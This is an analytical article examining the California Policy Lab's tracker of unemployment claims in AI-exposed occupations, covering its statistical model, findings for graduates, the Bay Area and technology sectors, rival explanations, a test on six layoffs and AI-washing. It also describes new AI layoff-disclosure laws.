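The extra 3,000 claims are an effect of AI only if claims from both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' claims grew at the same rate before ChatGPT's release. If one group's claims were already growing faster, the later gap may just continue that trend. If the growth rates matched for years, the assumption is more plausible, but something other than AI could still have affected one group at about the time of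 the release.

The release date is also only a rough starting point, because employers did not all adopt AI in November 2022. Any effect on jobs should have grown as more employers adopted it, so the researchers calculate a separate gap for each month.

Hyman and colleagues make two kinds of comparison for graduates, the Bay Area and technology industries:

- They compare high- and low-exposure claims within the group, for example among Bay Area residents. This removes anything that affects the whole group equally, such as a regional recession.
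- They compare the group's high-exposure claims with high-exposure claims from everyone else. This removes anything that affects exposed workers equally across the state, which could include AI itself. The comparison can detect AI only if its effect was larger in the chosen group, perhaps because Bay Area employers adopted it earlier.

Neither comparison can distinguish early AI layoffs from a slump in the technology industry, because both would affect programmers more than cleaners and San Francisco more than Fresno.

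### The equation

In compact form, the model in the technical appendix is:

Yᵢₜ = α + γDᵢ + λₜ + βₜDᵢ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the three-month average of initial claims from group i in month t, as an index with November 2022 set to 100.
- α is the comparison group's index in November 2022.
- Dᵢ is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for the comparison group.
- γ is the difference between the two groups' indices in November 2022.
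- λₜ is the change since November 2022 that both groups share.
- βₜ is the extra change in the group of interest, which is the result the researchers want.
- εᵢₜ is the error, the part of the index that the model leaves unexplained.

Both λₜ and βₜ are zero in November 2022, because that is the base month.

The index makes the model easy to solve. Both groups start at 100, so α is 100 and γ is 0. For the comparison group Dᵢ is 0, so λₜ is simply its index minus 100. Putting these values into the equation for the group of interest leaves:

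βₜ = index of the group of interest − index of the comparison group

In the invented example, βₜ for July 2023 is 150 − 120 = 30. Anyone with the spreadsheet could get the same result by subtraction, without running a regression.

The two groups supply 178 figures over the 89 months from January 2019 to May 2026, and the model has just as many coefficients (α, γ, 88 values of λₜ and 88 values of βₜ). It therefore fits every figure exactly, so the results have no standard errors and are accounting rather than estimates of ChatGPT's causal effect.

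The researchers could also judge whether the Bay Area's gap is unusually large by repeating the calculation for each of California's other 13 planning regions. If several had gaps of the same size, the Bay Area's gap would mean little. If the Bay Area's gap were the largest, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 14, assuming that claims vary equally in all regions. The appendix doesn't report such a check.

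### Two problems with the index

An unusual base month distorts the gap as well as the index. In the example, if a burst of reopened claims had raised the low-exposure base from 4,000 to 4,800, the July gap would be 50 instead of 30. The researchers partly guard against this in most of their comparisons by measuring the gap against its 2019 level.

The index also measures percentage growth, which exaggerates changes in groups that rarely file unemployment claims. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk is typically 20–80% lower in occupations exposed to language models, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. Suppose monthly claims rise from 5 to 7.5 per 1,000 computing workers and from 20 to 23 per 1,000 construction workers. The index would rise from 100 to 150 for computing and only to 115 for construction, even though claims per 1,000 workers rose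 by 2.5 in computing and 3 in construction.

### Graduates in exposed occupations

High-exposure claims from people with a bachelor's degree rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, according to Hyman and colleagues. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, reversing two-thirds of the increase but remaining about 23% above the November 2022 level.

The California Policy Lab's press release attributes nearly the same figures to people with a master's degree or PhD, probably by mistake. That group files about 14% of new high-exposure claims, or around 7,000 of the roughly 50,000 each month. People with a bachelor's degree file about 32%, or around 16,000, which fits the published figures much better.

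Graduates from low-exposure occupations are the natural comparison group, since they have similar education but worked in jobs where AI can do less of the work. Their claims also rose, but by less. The report's summary plays this down, stating that low-exposure workers had no noticeable change in trend. If graduates' claims rose in both kinds of occupation, part of the increase came from something that affected graduates generally.

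Graduates file only about 6% of new claims in the low-exposure group, or perhaps 3,000 a month, which makes the comparison noisy. The researchers also point out that jobs in this group are more seasonal.

The gap between high- and low-exposure claims from graduates was larger after ChatGPT's release than in November 2022, but the two groups had already been following different trends. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it harder to tell whether AI caused the change. They say they chose graduates because high-exposure claims from graduates had risen and stayed high. The comparison can show how that rise differed from the change in claims from other graduates, but it isn't an independent test of whether graduates were affected, because the researchers had already seen the rise.

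They also compare graduates with less educated people in high-exposure occupations. Graduates' claims rose more after ChatGPT's release, and the gap was larger than in 2019. Here too, changes in the months before the release make the result harder to interpret. The gap dipped sharply between January and November 2022, probably because less educated workers were filing many additional claims. Since the gap is set to zero in November, it must have been recovering from that dip before ChatGPT came out.

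AI replacement alone doesn't easily explain the contrast between graduates and other exposed workers. Customer service representatives and clerks are among the most exposed on the potential measure, and many don't have a degree. If employers were mainly replacing people whose tasks a language model can do, claims from these workers should also have risen. But the researchers attribute the slight statewide rise in high-exposure claims to larger rises in particular groups, so claims from other exposed workers probably rose little. A downturn in professional and technology jobs would explain that pattern more easily, although AI may also have affected coding and analysis before call centres.

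### The San Francisco Bay Area

The researchers expected early effects in the Bay Area because many AI companies are based there and local employers adopted AI early. On the observed measure, high-exposure claims from the region rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of California.

The "Bay Area" in this comparison is smaller than usual, covering only the Bay–Peninsula planning region of San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties. Oakland and Berkeley are in the East Bay region, so they count as part of the rest of California. Because the tracker assigns people to the region where they live, a programmer who commutes from Oakland to San Francisco is in the comparison group. This probably makes the gap between the two areas look smaller than it is.

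The mean exposure score of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. It peaked in mid-2023 and then stayed above its 2019 level. Hyman and colleagues take the early rise as a sign that the tracker was picking up technology trends less related to AI. They argue that the continued high scores in 2025 and 2026 indicate that "AI-related developments have played a role". This conclusion is stronger than the data support, and the report itself warns that nobody can conclusively attribute these patterns to AI.

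An early rise in the mean score doesn't necessarily show that more exposed workers were losing jobs. Suppose 5,000 claimants score 0.6 and another 5,000 score 0.1, for a mean of 0.35. If claims from the low-scoring group fall to 3,000, the mean rises to 0.41 even though the high-scoring group filed no more claims. Something similar may have happened in 2022, when low-exposure workers were filing many additional claims after the pandemic. The mean would have risen as those claims subsided.

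The same additional claims weaken the comparison of high- and low-exposure claims within the Bay Area. The gap between the two was larger after ChatGPT's release than in November 2022 or in 2019, but it had narrowed during 2022 and was already widening again before the release.

Comparing high-exposure claims in the Bay Area with those elsewhere in California avoids this problem because it leaves out low-exposure workers. Hyman and colleagues found no confounding difference in trend before ChatGPT's release and a persistent gap afterwards, which they describe as some of their strongest evidence. The result is good evidence that exposed workers in the Bay Area fared worse than exposed workers elsewhere in the state.

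The gap is much weaker evidence that AI was the cause. The similar trends before the release make it unlikely that the gap came from a slow drift that began years earlier. But they don't rule out a new shock in late 2022 or 2023 that mainly affected the Bay Area, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. To separate the effects of AI from those of a technology slump, the researchers could compare Bay Area workers in the same exposed occupations inside and outside technology companies. If accountants at hospitals and law firms also began to file more claims, a technology slump would be a less convincing explanation. According to the report, future analyses may look at differences within regions and industries.

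### Technology industries

The researchers use two broad sectors to represent technology. The Information sector includes software publishers, but also film, broadcasting and newspapers. Professional Services includes companies that design computer systems, along with law firms, accountants and advertising agencies. High-exposure claims from both sectors increased sharply in 2023. They rose more than low-exposure claims from the same sectors and more than high-exposure claims from other industries. Both gaps were larger than in 2019.

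Claims from Professional Services then stayed high, while the California Policy Lab reports that claims from Information had returned to their level before generative AI. That return fits a temporary shock better than increasing AI layoffs at software publishers, unless companies in the sector had already cut the jobs that AI could do.

The 2023 Hollywood strikes may have contributed to the rise in Information. Writers were on strike from May to September and actors from July to November, which stopped much of film and television production and left many other people without work. Some of them, such as editors and office staff, work in exposed occupations. The strikes would affect a sector-wide figure more in California than in almost any other state.

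According to the report's notes, the industry data end in the second quarter of 2025. Yet its limitations section describes high claims in technology sectors lasting into May 2026, and the press release dates the levelling-off in Information to late 2025. Unless the researchers had later data that they don't mention, the industry figures can't support either statement. The report can support only the finding that claims from Professional Services were still high in mid-2025. Its 2025 industry figures also cover only half a year, so seasonal differences could affect comparisons with earlier years.

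The finance and insurance industry would make a useful test because it has the largest share of high-exposure claims on both measures, so AI layoffs should be visible there as well as in technology. The researchers group it with farming and construction under "all other industries" in their comparison. If high-exposure claims had risen as much in finance and insurance as in technology, the evidence that AI was the cause would be stronger. Outsiders can check this because the spreadsheet has claims by industry.

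### Age, gender, race and ethnicity

High-exposure claims rose in similar proportions in all the age groups the researchers plotted, from 25 to 65. These claims were already trending slightly upward before the pandemic. The age comparison is weak evidence about young workers, who are less likely to appear in the claims data.

On the potential measure, men's and women's claims both peaked in July 2023 and have since moved back towards their average before ChatGPT, with women's claims falling slightly more. These two groups include almost all claimants, so their claims also indicate that high-exposure claims as a whole have lost much of their 2023 increase. On the observed measure, men's claims followed a similar pattern but varied more over time.

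Hyman and colleagues do not find large disproportionate differences by race or ethnicity. Asian claimants were the main exception. On the potential measure, their high-exposure claims rose by more than 25% by July 2023 and were still elevated in May 2026. Before ChatGPT's release, their claims had been below the November 2022 level. The difference from other groups was smaller on the observed measure, and claims from Asian workers in low-exposure occupations also rose, but by less.

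The rise among Asian claimants may partly repeat the Bay Area and technology findings, because Asian workers make up a large share of the Bay Area's technology workforce. A laid-off Asian software engineer from San Jose with a bachelor's degree could appear in the results for graduates, the Bay Area, Professional Services and Asian claimants, so one round of layoffs at a few large technology companies could raise all four. The California Policy Lab writes that similar patterns across multiple measures increase its confidence in the findings. Comparing measures is a reasonable check on the exposure scores, but agreement between overlapping groups adds much less confidence than agreement between separate ones.

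### Rival explanations

The researchers mention several other possible causes, including reduced hiring in technology after the pandemic, high interest rates and changing economic conditions. Two others, moving work abroad and cutting staff to pay for AI, could also affect exposed occupations in particular. The table compares how each would probably affect high-exposure claims.

| Possible cause | Could explain the 2023 peak? | Could explain higher claims in 2025–26? |
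|---|---|---|
| End of pandemic over-hiring | Yes | Only through lasting after-effects |
| Higher interest rates | Yes | Partly |
| Moving work abroad | Probably only a small part | Yes |
| Cuts to pay for AI investment | Probably only a small part | Yes |
| AI doing the work | Probably only a small part | Yes |

Technology companies hired rapidly during the remote-work boom and then cut back when demand returned to normal. This explains why claims rose most among graduates, in the Bay Area and in technology sectors, and why they peaked in 2023. Hyman and colleagues agree that the initial rise probably reflects the labour market adjusting after the pandemic. This explanation fits the later years less well, since companies should have finished reversing a two-year hiring boom well before 2026.

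Interest rates strongly affect technology companies because many of them borrow or rely on investors to fund growth that will become profitable only years later. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates from March 2022 to July 2023, the month when graduates' claims peaked. This timing fits the early-2022 rise in unemployment risk that Frank and colleagues found in exposed occupations. The risk then stabilised in the quarters after ChatGPT's release, when the rise should have accelerated if AI had been the main cause. Their measure covers people who are still on benefits, so it also depends on how long people take to find work, whereas the tracker counts people who file. California's computing workers were an exception to the national pattern.

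The effects of moving work abroad are particularly hard to distinguish from those of AI. If a programmer or customer service representative works entirely on a computer, a language model may be able to help with the job, but somebody in another country could also do it. Many of the jobs that companies can move will therefore have high exposure scores. Companies can also keep moving work abroad for years, which could produce a lasting rise in claims. The two causes can also combine, for example if translation software allows a company to serve Californian customers from a cheaper location.

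A company may also lay people off to free money for data centres, chips or AI specialists. AI then contributes to the layoffs without taking over the workers' jobs. Calling this displacement would be misleading, because the company might have cut the same jobs to pay for any other large investment. But these layoffs would be concentrated in the Bay Area and would increase as AI spending grew, so the comparisons can't separate them from layoffs in which AI replaced workers. The distinction also matters to workers, because if the company has only run short of money for salaries, another employer may still need their skills.

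The RAND economist Jeffrey Wenger says in Route Fifty that people see AI doing data entry or drafting messages and immediately assume that employment has fallen as a result, without considering other possibilities. The tracker could encourage the same mistake, because a high exposure score makes AI the most obvious explanation for any rise in claims.

### Does the persistence of the rise point to AI?

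The researchers' main argument for AI as the explanation is that claims stayed high into 2025 and 2026. They find it difficult to identify another explanation, although they accept that one may exist. The length of the rise somewhat weakens the pandemic explanation, because a company that hired too many people in 2021 had little reason to still be correcting the mistake in May 2026.

It is less effective against the other explanations. Interest rates remained well above their 2021 level through 2025. Companies can keep moving work abroad for many years, and AI investment has grown since 2023. Even a temporary shock can have a lasting effect on the number of claims, because someone who loses a permanent job in 2023 may take a series of less secure jobs and file again each time one ends.

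The argument also depends on the baseline. The 16,000 claims a month from people with a bachelor's degree in May 2026 are high compared with November 2022, an unusual base month. Hyman and colleagues report that claims were also above their pre-pandemic level, which is a better comparison. But without employment figures, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from growth in the number of graduates in exposed occupations.

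The main objection to blaming AI for the rise is its timing. Claims peaked in mid-2023, only about eight months after ChatGPT's release. The report cites figures showing that business adoption of AI rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. Adoption was therefore probably still low in mid-2023, and large companies usually need time to test a new system before they cut the jobs it might replace. As adoption spread, claims from graduates fell by more than a quarter from their peak. If AI were the main cause, they should have risen.

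The objection is strong for the peak but doesn't rule out a smaller AI effect later. Suppose the end of the hiring boom added 9,000 monthly claims from graduates in July 2023 and 1,000 in May 2026, while AI added none in 2023 and 2,000 in 2026. Total claims would be 9,000 above the base and then 3,000 above it, which matches the published figures. Those figures would also match if AI added nothing and other causes accounted for all 3,000, so they can't show whether AI added any claims in 2026.

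AI probably caused little of the 2023 peak and may have caused some of what remained. The next few years should help separate the explanations, because the after-effects of the pandemic should keep fading while an AI effect should grow as companies hand over more work to AI. A renewed rise in graduates' high-exposure claims, without a similar rise in low-exposure claims, would suggest that AI was the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the rise also appeared in finance and in regions with few technology companies. The California Policy Lab's monthly notes through the October 2026 data contain no new findings about particular groups, so readers have to follow these trends in the dashboard or the spreadsheet.

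### What data on AI adoption would add

According to Hyman and colleagues, researchers would need to know which companies have adopted AI to attribute job losses to it definitively. EDD's records already identify each claimant's last employer. If the researchers also knew when each employer began to use AI and for which tasks, they could compare people in the same occupation, industry and region whose employers made different choices about AI.

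In a hypothetical example, one group of insurance companies automated customer service in 2025 and another did not. Before 2025, both groups had 10 unemployment claims a month for every 1,000 customer service representatives. Afterwards, the adopters had 14 and the others had 11. The same industry slump and interest rates affected both groups, so the estimated effect of AI is 3 extra claims a month per 1,000 representatives.

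With adoption dates, researchers would also not have to treat November 2022 as the starting point for everyone. If claims rose at each company shortly after it adopted AI, whether in 2023 or 2026, a single event such as the end of the pandemic boom could not easily explain the pattern.

The Ramp and Revelio research described by Semafor shows that researchers can already link companies' AI spending to changes in their headcount. The main weakness of this approach is that companies choose whether to adopt AI. Successful companies may have more money to spend on both software and staff, which would make AI appear to increase employment even if it had no effect. The bias could also go the other way if struggling companies adopted AI while cutting costs they would have cut anyway.

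Spending records don't show what the AI does, either. A company that buys AI to help its lawyers could have the same bill as one that buys it to replace its call centre. A company that lays people off to pay for AI would also look like one that replaced them with it. Researchers would need to know which jobs the AI affected and compare unemployment claims from workers in those jobs with claims from other workers at the same company.

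The comparison would still miss some of AI's effects. If an insurer uses AI to lower its prices and takes customers from a rival, the rival may lay off staff even though it hasn't adopted AI. Those workers would be in the comparison group, so their unemployment claims would make AI's effect look smaller. A study of companies would therefore also have to measure changes across the industry.

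## Testing the tracker on layoffs that employers blamed on AI

Researchers can't yet link the claims to records of which companies use AI, but some employers have said publicly that AI led them to cut staff. Hyman and colleagues picked six of these employers and found that their layoffs appeared in the claims data within the week. Any other large layoff at a technology company might have looked the same, though, and the researchers had to rely on the employers' explanations for the cuts.

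### The six employers

The researchers searched a list of technology layoff announcements for employers that had described their cuts as AI-driven. They used company statements and press coverage to choose six large employers where AI adoption was a plausible reason for the layoffs and the layoffs didn't look like general cost-cutting. The cuts took place between March 2024 and April 2025.

The researchers dated each layoff using the employer's WARN notice. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give workers and the state 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill SB 951. The researchers then counted the initial claims linked to each employer from ten weeks before the planned layoff date to ten weeks after.

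Before the layoffs, there were about 100 claims a week, which the researchers consider normal turnover. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. The peak was probably several hundred a week, since the chart's axis labels stop at 600. A disproportionate number of the claims came from occupations with high exposure on the observed measure, which is based on Claude use. The researchers don't report a breakdown by the potential measure.

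Confidentiality rules prevent the researchers from publishing totals for each layoff, and they don't name the employers. The public spreadsheet has no figures by employer either, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether AI was a likely cause of the six layoffs.

### How many of the workers filed

Hyman and colleagues estimate that roughly 58% of the affected workers filed a claim within ten weeks, after adjusting for normal turnover. They don't publish the calculation, but it probably works like this invented example. Six employers lay off 2,000 people, and 2,160 claims follow over ten weeks. Normal turnover accounts for 100 claims a week, or 1,000 in total, so the layoffs account for the other 1,160, which is 58% of 2,000.

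The calculated filing rate depends on the allowance for normal turnover. An employer that has just made a mass layoff may dismiss fewer people than usual in the following weeks. If claims from normal turnover had fallen to 80 a week in the example, the layoffs would account for 1,360 claims and the filing rate would be 68%. The calculated rate would also be too low if the employers cut fewer jobs than they had announced.

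The 58% estimate falls between the 45% that Lachowska and colleagues found in Washington State and the 60–73% that a national survey implied for California. It may not apply to smaller layoffs. Workers with 60 days' notice have time to find another job before they need benefits, which lowers the rate. But an employer that has announced a mass layoff can hardly say it fired everyone for misconduct, so its former staff have less reason to fear a dispute over their claims, which raises the rate.

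### What the test shows about the tracker

The test gives good evidence that claims respond quickly to large layoffs. If most people had waited until their savings or severance pay ran out, claims would have risen gradually over the ten weeks. The test is also the best available evidence against the objection that people in exposed occupations don't bother to file, because it starts with people who lost their jobs and estimates how many of them claimed. The researchers don't break the result down by pay, so customer service staff may have filed much more often than software developers.

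The test doesn't establish Hyman and colleagues' broader conclusion that the tracker is sensitive enough to detect AI-driven job loss when it occurs. The researchers knew which employers to look for and when the layoffs would happen, so they could compare a few hundred claims with a normal level of 100. Dashboard users don't have this information and see only a statewide total.

In the invented example, even if all 1,160 extra claims came from high-exposure occupations and fell within the same three months, they would raise the three-month average by 387, or about 0.6% of the roughly 65,000 high-exposure claims on the observed measure. The real layoffs were spread over more than a year, so their effect in any one month was probably smaller. The researchers say that such layoffs have not been large enough to show up in the statewide trends.

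The California Policy Lab also takes the result as a sign that the tracker can detect AI-related layoffs "in near real time". But for layoffs like these six, the state would already have had a WARN notice about two months before the claims arrived. The tracker is more useful as an early warning when employers don't have to file a notice, but the researchers didn't test any layoffs of that kind.

### The missing comparison

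The researchers didn't repeat the test with technology layoffs that had other causes. Meta, for example, cut 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division in January 2026 while moving money towards AI devices, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). AI hadn't taken over their work, but these staff would have filed claims at about the same time and from many of the same occupations as staff replaced by AI.

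The high share of claims from exposed occupations doesn't show that AI caused these layoffs. Across California, 38% of claims from 2023 to 2025 came from occupations with high exposure on the observed measure. A technology company employs so many programmers and other office staff that almost any layoff there would produce a higher share than that.

A better test would compare the six layoffs with six others of similar size, at similar companies, that followed a lost contract or a failed product. Suppose 75% of claims came from high-exposure occupations after the layoffs blamed on AI and 55% after the others. The exposure scores would help distinguish the two kinds of layoff. If the share were 75% for both, the scores would only identify the kind of company. EDD has the records for this comparison, because WARN notices and claims both identify the employer.

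The researchers could also compare each employer's claims before and after its layoff. If 70% of claims were high exposure both during normal turnover and after the layoff, the company would have cut exposed and less exposed jobs in the usual proportions. Hyman and colleagues plot both groups of claims for every week but don't report how the high-exposure share changed.

### Employers that overstate AI's role

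The test also assumes that employers gave the real reason for their layoffs. Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026) describes two practices that Forrester, a market research firm, calls "AI-washing". Some companies use AI to justify layoffs they are making for other reasons. Others cut jobs that AI can't do yet because they expect it to do the work later. In the second case, AI influenced the decision but hasn't replaced anyone yet.

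Companies have several reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Oxford Economics suspected in January 2026 that some were presenting layoffs as good news to avoid admitting that they had hired too many people. In Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab suggested that companies may also blame AI because blaming the cost of tariffs could anger politicians.

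Employers can also cite AI to make moving jobs abroad sound more acceptable. Duneja (2026) reports in *The AI layoff question* that the Australian airline Qantas is cutting 850 jobs in what it calls an AI-driven overhaul, while also outsourcing some office work overseas. The union representing the staff accused the airline of using AI "to launder" its cuts. AI and outsourcing could each explain part of the cuts.

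Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway (Fortune, 2026). He added that AI was displacing some workers and that he didn't know the exact proportion of each.

Most of this is informed suspicion, but some evidence is more systematic. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, summarises his team's research in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The team examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Layoffs attributed to AI became more frequent as AI investments did, and some companies cut staff to free up money before investing. Ma also cites a study in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. If they are right, few of those companies can have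 needed fewer people because AI was doing the work.

Ma's team found that the average share-price reaction to these announcements was close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. Managers may still hope for a reaction like Block's, so the finding weakens the investor explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Employers now blame AI for job cuts much more often. In the first seven months of 2026, US employers blamed it for 112,713 announced cuts, more than twice the total for all of 2025, even though job cuts overall fell by 41% compared with the same months a year earlier. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The figures record the reasons employers gave, so they would rise whether AI was replacing more people or had only become a more popular excuse. By contrast,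 no company blamed AI on New York's official layoff form in the first year.

None of this shows that the six employers in the test misled anyone. Their layoffs happened before most of the evidence on AI-washing appeared. The researchers also tried to exclude ordinary cost-cutting, but they relied on company statements and press reports, which often repeat what the company said.

### How many layoffs would move the average

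The 58% filing rate makes it possible to estimate how large a wave of layoffs would have to be before the tracker's main figure changed noticeably. High-exposure claims on the potential measure average about 50,000 a month, so a 5% rise is 2,500. Because the average covers three months, a single month would need three times as many extra claims:

extra claims = 3 × 5% × 50,000 = 7,500

layoffs = 7,500 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 12,900

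The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **Everyone who loses a job worked in a high-exposure occupation.** If only 60% did, it would take about 21,600 layoffs.
- **The filing rate is 58%.** At 45% it would take about 16,700 layoffs, and at 73% about 10,300.
- **Everyone who files does so in the same month.** If the claims were spread over ten weeks, the average would still rise by about 5%, but it would take up to two months longer.
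- **Other high-exposure claims don't change.** A fall of 7,500 in ordinary claims that month would hide the whole wave.

The table applies the same method to larger rises and to the observed measure, using its October 2026 average of 64,500.

| Measure | Rise in the three-month average | Extra claims in one month | Layoffs of exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 5% | 7,500 | 12,900 |
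| Potential | 10% | 15,000 | 25,900 |
| Observed | 5% | 9,700 | 16,700 |
| Observed | 10% | 19,400 | 33,400 |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, since the California Policy Lab has not published a warning threshold. A 5% rise might not attract attention, since the unadjusted average on the observed measure fell by 9.1% in the Lab's September 2026 release alone. It would probably stand out more in the seasonally adjusted figures, which fell by no more than 2% in October.

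It takes fewer layoffs to raise the average for a smaller group. People with a bachelor's degree filed about 16,000 high-exposure claims a month in May 2026, so about 4,100 layoffs among them would raise their average by 5%. The breakdowns are therefore worth watching as well as the statewide total, although figures for small groups also fluctuate more.

### Comparison with real layoffs

A total of 12,900 layoffs in one month would be very large by recent standards. Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey said a much smaller team could do more with the company's new tools. Even if all 4,000 had lived in California and worked in exposed occupations, they would have filed about 2,300 claims and raised the three-month average by 1.5%. Salesforce also cut 4,000 customer support jobs, citing its AI product, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or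 Is it 'AI Washing'?*. Reaching 12,900 would take more than three cuts of this size in the same month.

WARN notices give a rough idea of how many Californians lose their jobs in large layoffs. CaliforniaWarn's *California WARN Act Tracker*, an unofficial count of the notices filed with EDD, listed 26,791 affected workers for 2026 by late May, or 5,000 to 6,000 a month. Another unofficial count, the *California WARN Layoff Monitor*, listed 63,013 from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, or about 4,000 a month. The wave would therefore have to be two to three times as large as the total in a typical month's notices, which includes staff at restaurants, supermarkets and a brewery.

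The national figures support the same conclusion. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to a Chinese financial news report (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). To raise the average by 5%, more than 60% of those AI-related cuts would have had to fall on exposed workers in California in a single month. Many announced cuts also take months or years to carry out.

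### Gradual cuts

Companies can also cut staff gradually. A permanent 5% rise in claims would mean 2,500 extra claims every month, which would take about 4,300 layoffs of exposed workers a month, or roughly 52,000 a year. If AI displaced 2,000 exposed workers a month, or 24,000 a year, average monthly claims would rise by only about 2.3%, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

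Many of these layoffs would not appear in a WARN notice. The federal rules apply to employers with at least 100 full-time staff and generally to cuts of 50 or more people within 30 days. California's law covers somewhat smaller employers, but its threshold for a mass layoff is also 50 people in 30 days. A company could lay off 20 customer service representatives a month for a year, or 240 people in total, without reaching that threshold.

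The tracker has an advantage here because it counts those workers' claims whether or not their employer filed a notice. But if 58% of the workers file claims, one such company adds only about 12 claims a month. Around 215 companies would have to make similar layoffs at the same time to raise the average by 5%.

Some of the cuts that companies link most openly to AI would add few or no unemployment claims, because they involve unfilled jobs or contractors. Built In reports that the payments company Klarna shrank its workforce by 40% through a hiring freeze motivated by AI, and that the language-learning company Duolingo said it would stop using contractors for work AI can handle.

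## Checking the tracker against other measures of AI job loss

A hiring freeze like Klarna's produces no unemployment claims, so the tracker would miss it even if every laid-off Californian filed one. The Policy Lab's researchers advise reading the tracker alongside other evidence. The main alternatives cover what employers say about their layoffs, who has a job and how many jobs exist.

| Measure | What it counts | What it adds to claims | What it misses |
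|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Large layoffs reported to a state | The employer's stated reason | Small layoffs, and reasons employers don't disclose |
| Announcements | Job cuts that companies make public | Plans, often long before anyone leaves | Unannounced cuts, and whether planned cuts happen |
| Household surveys | Who has a job, who wants one and in what occupation | People who can't claim benefits or don't file | Small changes in small groups |
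| Payroll records | People on employers' payrolls | Slower hiring as well as layoffs | Self-employed people, and the reason a payroll shrank |
| Job totals and openings | Jobs that exist or that employers advertise | Jobs that employers never created | The reason employers didn't create them |

### What employers tell the state

New York has asked about AI on its layoff form since 2025. None of the more than 160 companies that had filed by mid-2026 blamed AI, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices blaming AI in December.

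If AI had contributed to 5% of those layoffs and every employer had answered accurately, the probability that none of the 160 companies would mention it would be about 1 in 3,700. At 2%, it would be about 1 in 25. This suggests that either AI was a factor in very few large layoffs in New York or employers aren't disclosing it. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

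Even accurate answers would miss a drop in hiring, because a company that stops recruiting junior programmers has no layoff to report. Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a steep fall in entry-level technology hiring in New York City in recent years.

A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would cover some of this. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Both houses passed the bill around the start of June. Its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

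Since October 2026, Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 has required employers to say in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Two months of notices from a small state are too few to compare with New York's.

California will soon have a similar rule. Newsom's executive order in May directed EDD to recommend what else employers might have to disclose in WARN notices, according to Duane Morris' *New Developments for California Employers* (2026). The legislature then passed its own requirement, SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September. SB 951 was one of eight AI bills that unions had pressed him to sign. He enacted only some of them, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026).

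From July 2027, employers in California must disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. EDD must publish a statewide summary every quarter and study AI's effect on hiring and the workplace. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. Companies that cut staff gradually will therefore still not have to disclose whether AI caused the cuts.

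Researchers could also use the disclosures to compare claims after layoffs blamed on AI with claims after other layoffs, which the test of six employers did not do. That comparison would be impossible if California employers answered as New York employers have.

Giella reports that Congress is considering a national version. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when layoffs are related to AI. House members introduced their own version in June 2026. One of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, says it would also produce data on changes in hiring, which neither WARN notices nor claims provide.

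### What companies announce

Companies blame AI for job cuts much more readily in public than on New York's form. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, US employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January through November 2026, or 21% of the total. In the same period of 2025, they cited it for 54,694, or about 5%.

The monthly figures vary widely. CFi.CN reports that November's 20,992 AI-related cuts were more than 16 times October's. Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, but for only about 8,700 in August, September and October together. A few large companies can determine a month's figure, and the cuts they announce may come much later. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Any resulting claims will be spread over several years.

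Challenger has counted 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023, when it began tracking that reason separately. About 193,000 of them came before November 2026. Goldman Sachs counted a similar number, 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Both counts rely on companies' own explanations, which may overstate AI's role, so their similarity doesn't confirm that AI caused the cuts.

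AI layoffs can rise without raising total layoffs. Employers blamed AI for about 88,000 more cuts in 2026 than in the first 11 months of 2025, but announced about 566,000 fewer cuts for other reasons. Much of that fall was in government, where Blumenfeld reports a 92% drop. Announced cuts in California fell by 21%, to 137,050. A fall like this could offset a rise in AI layoffs in the tracker.

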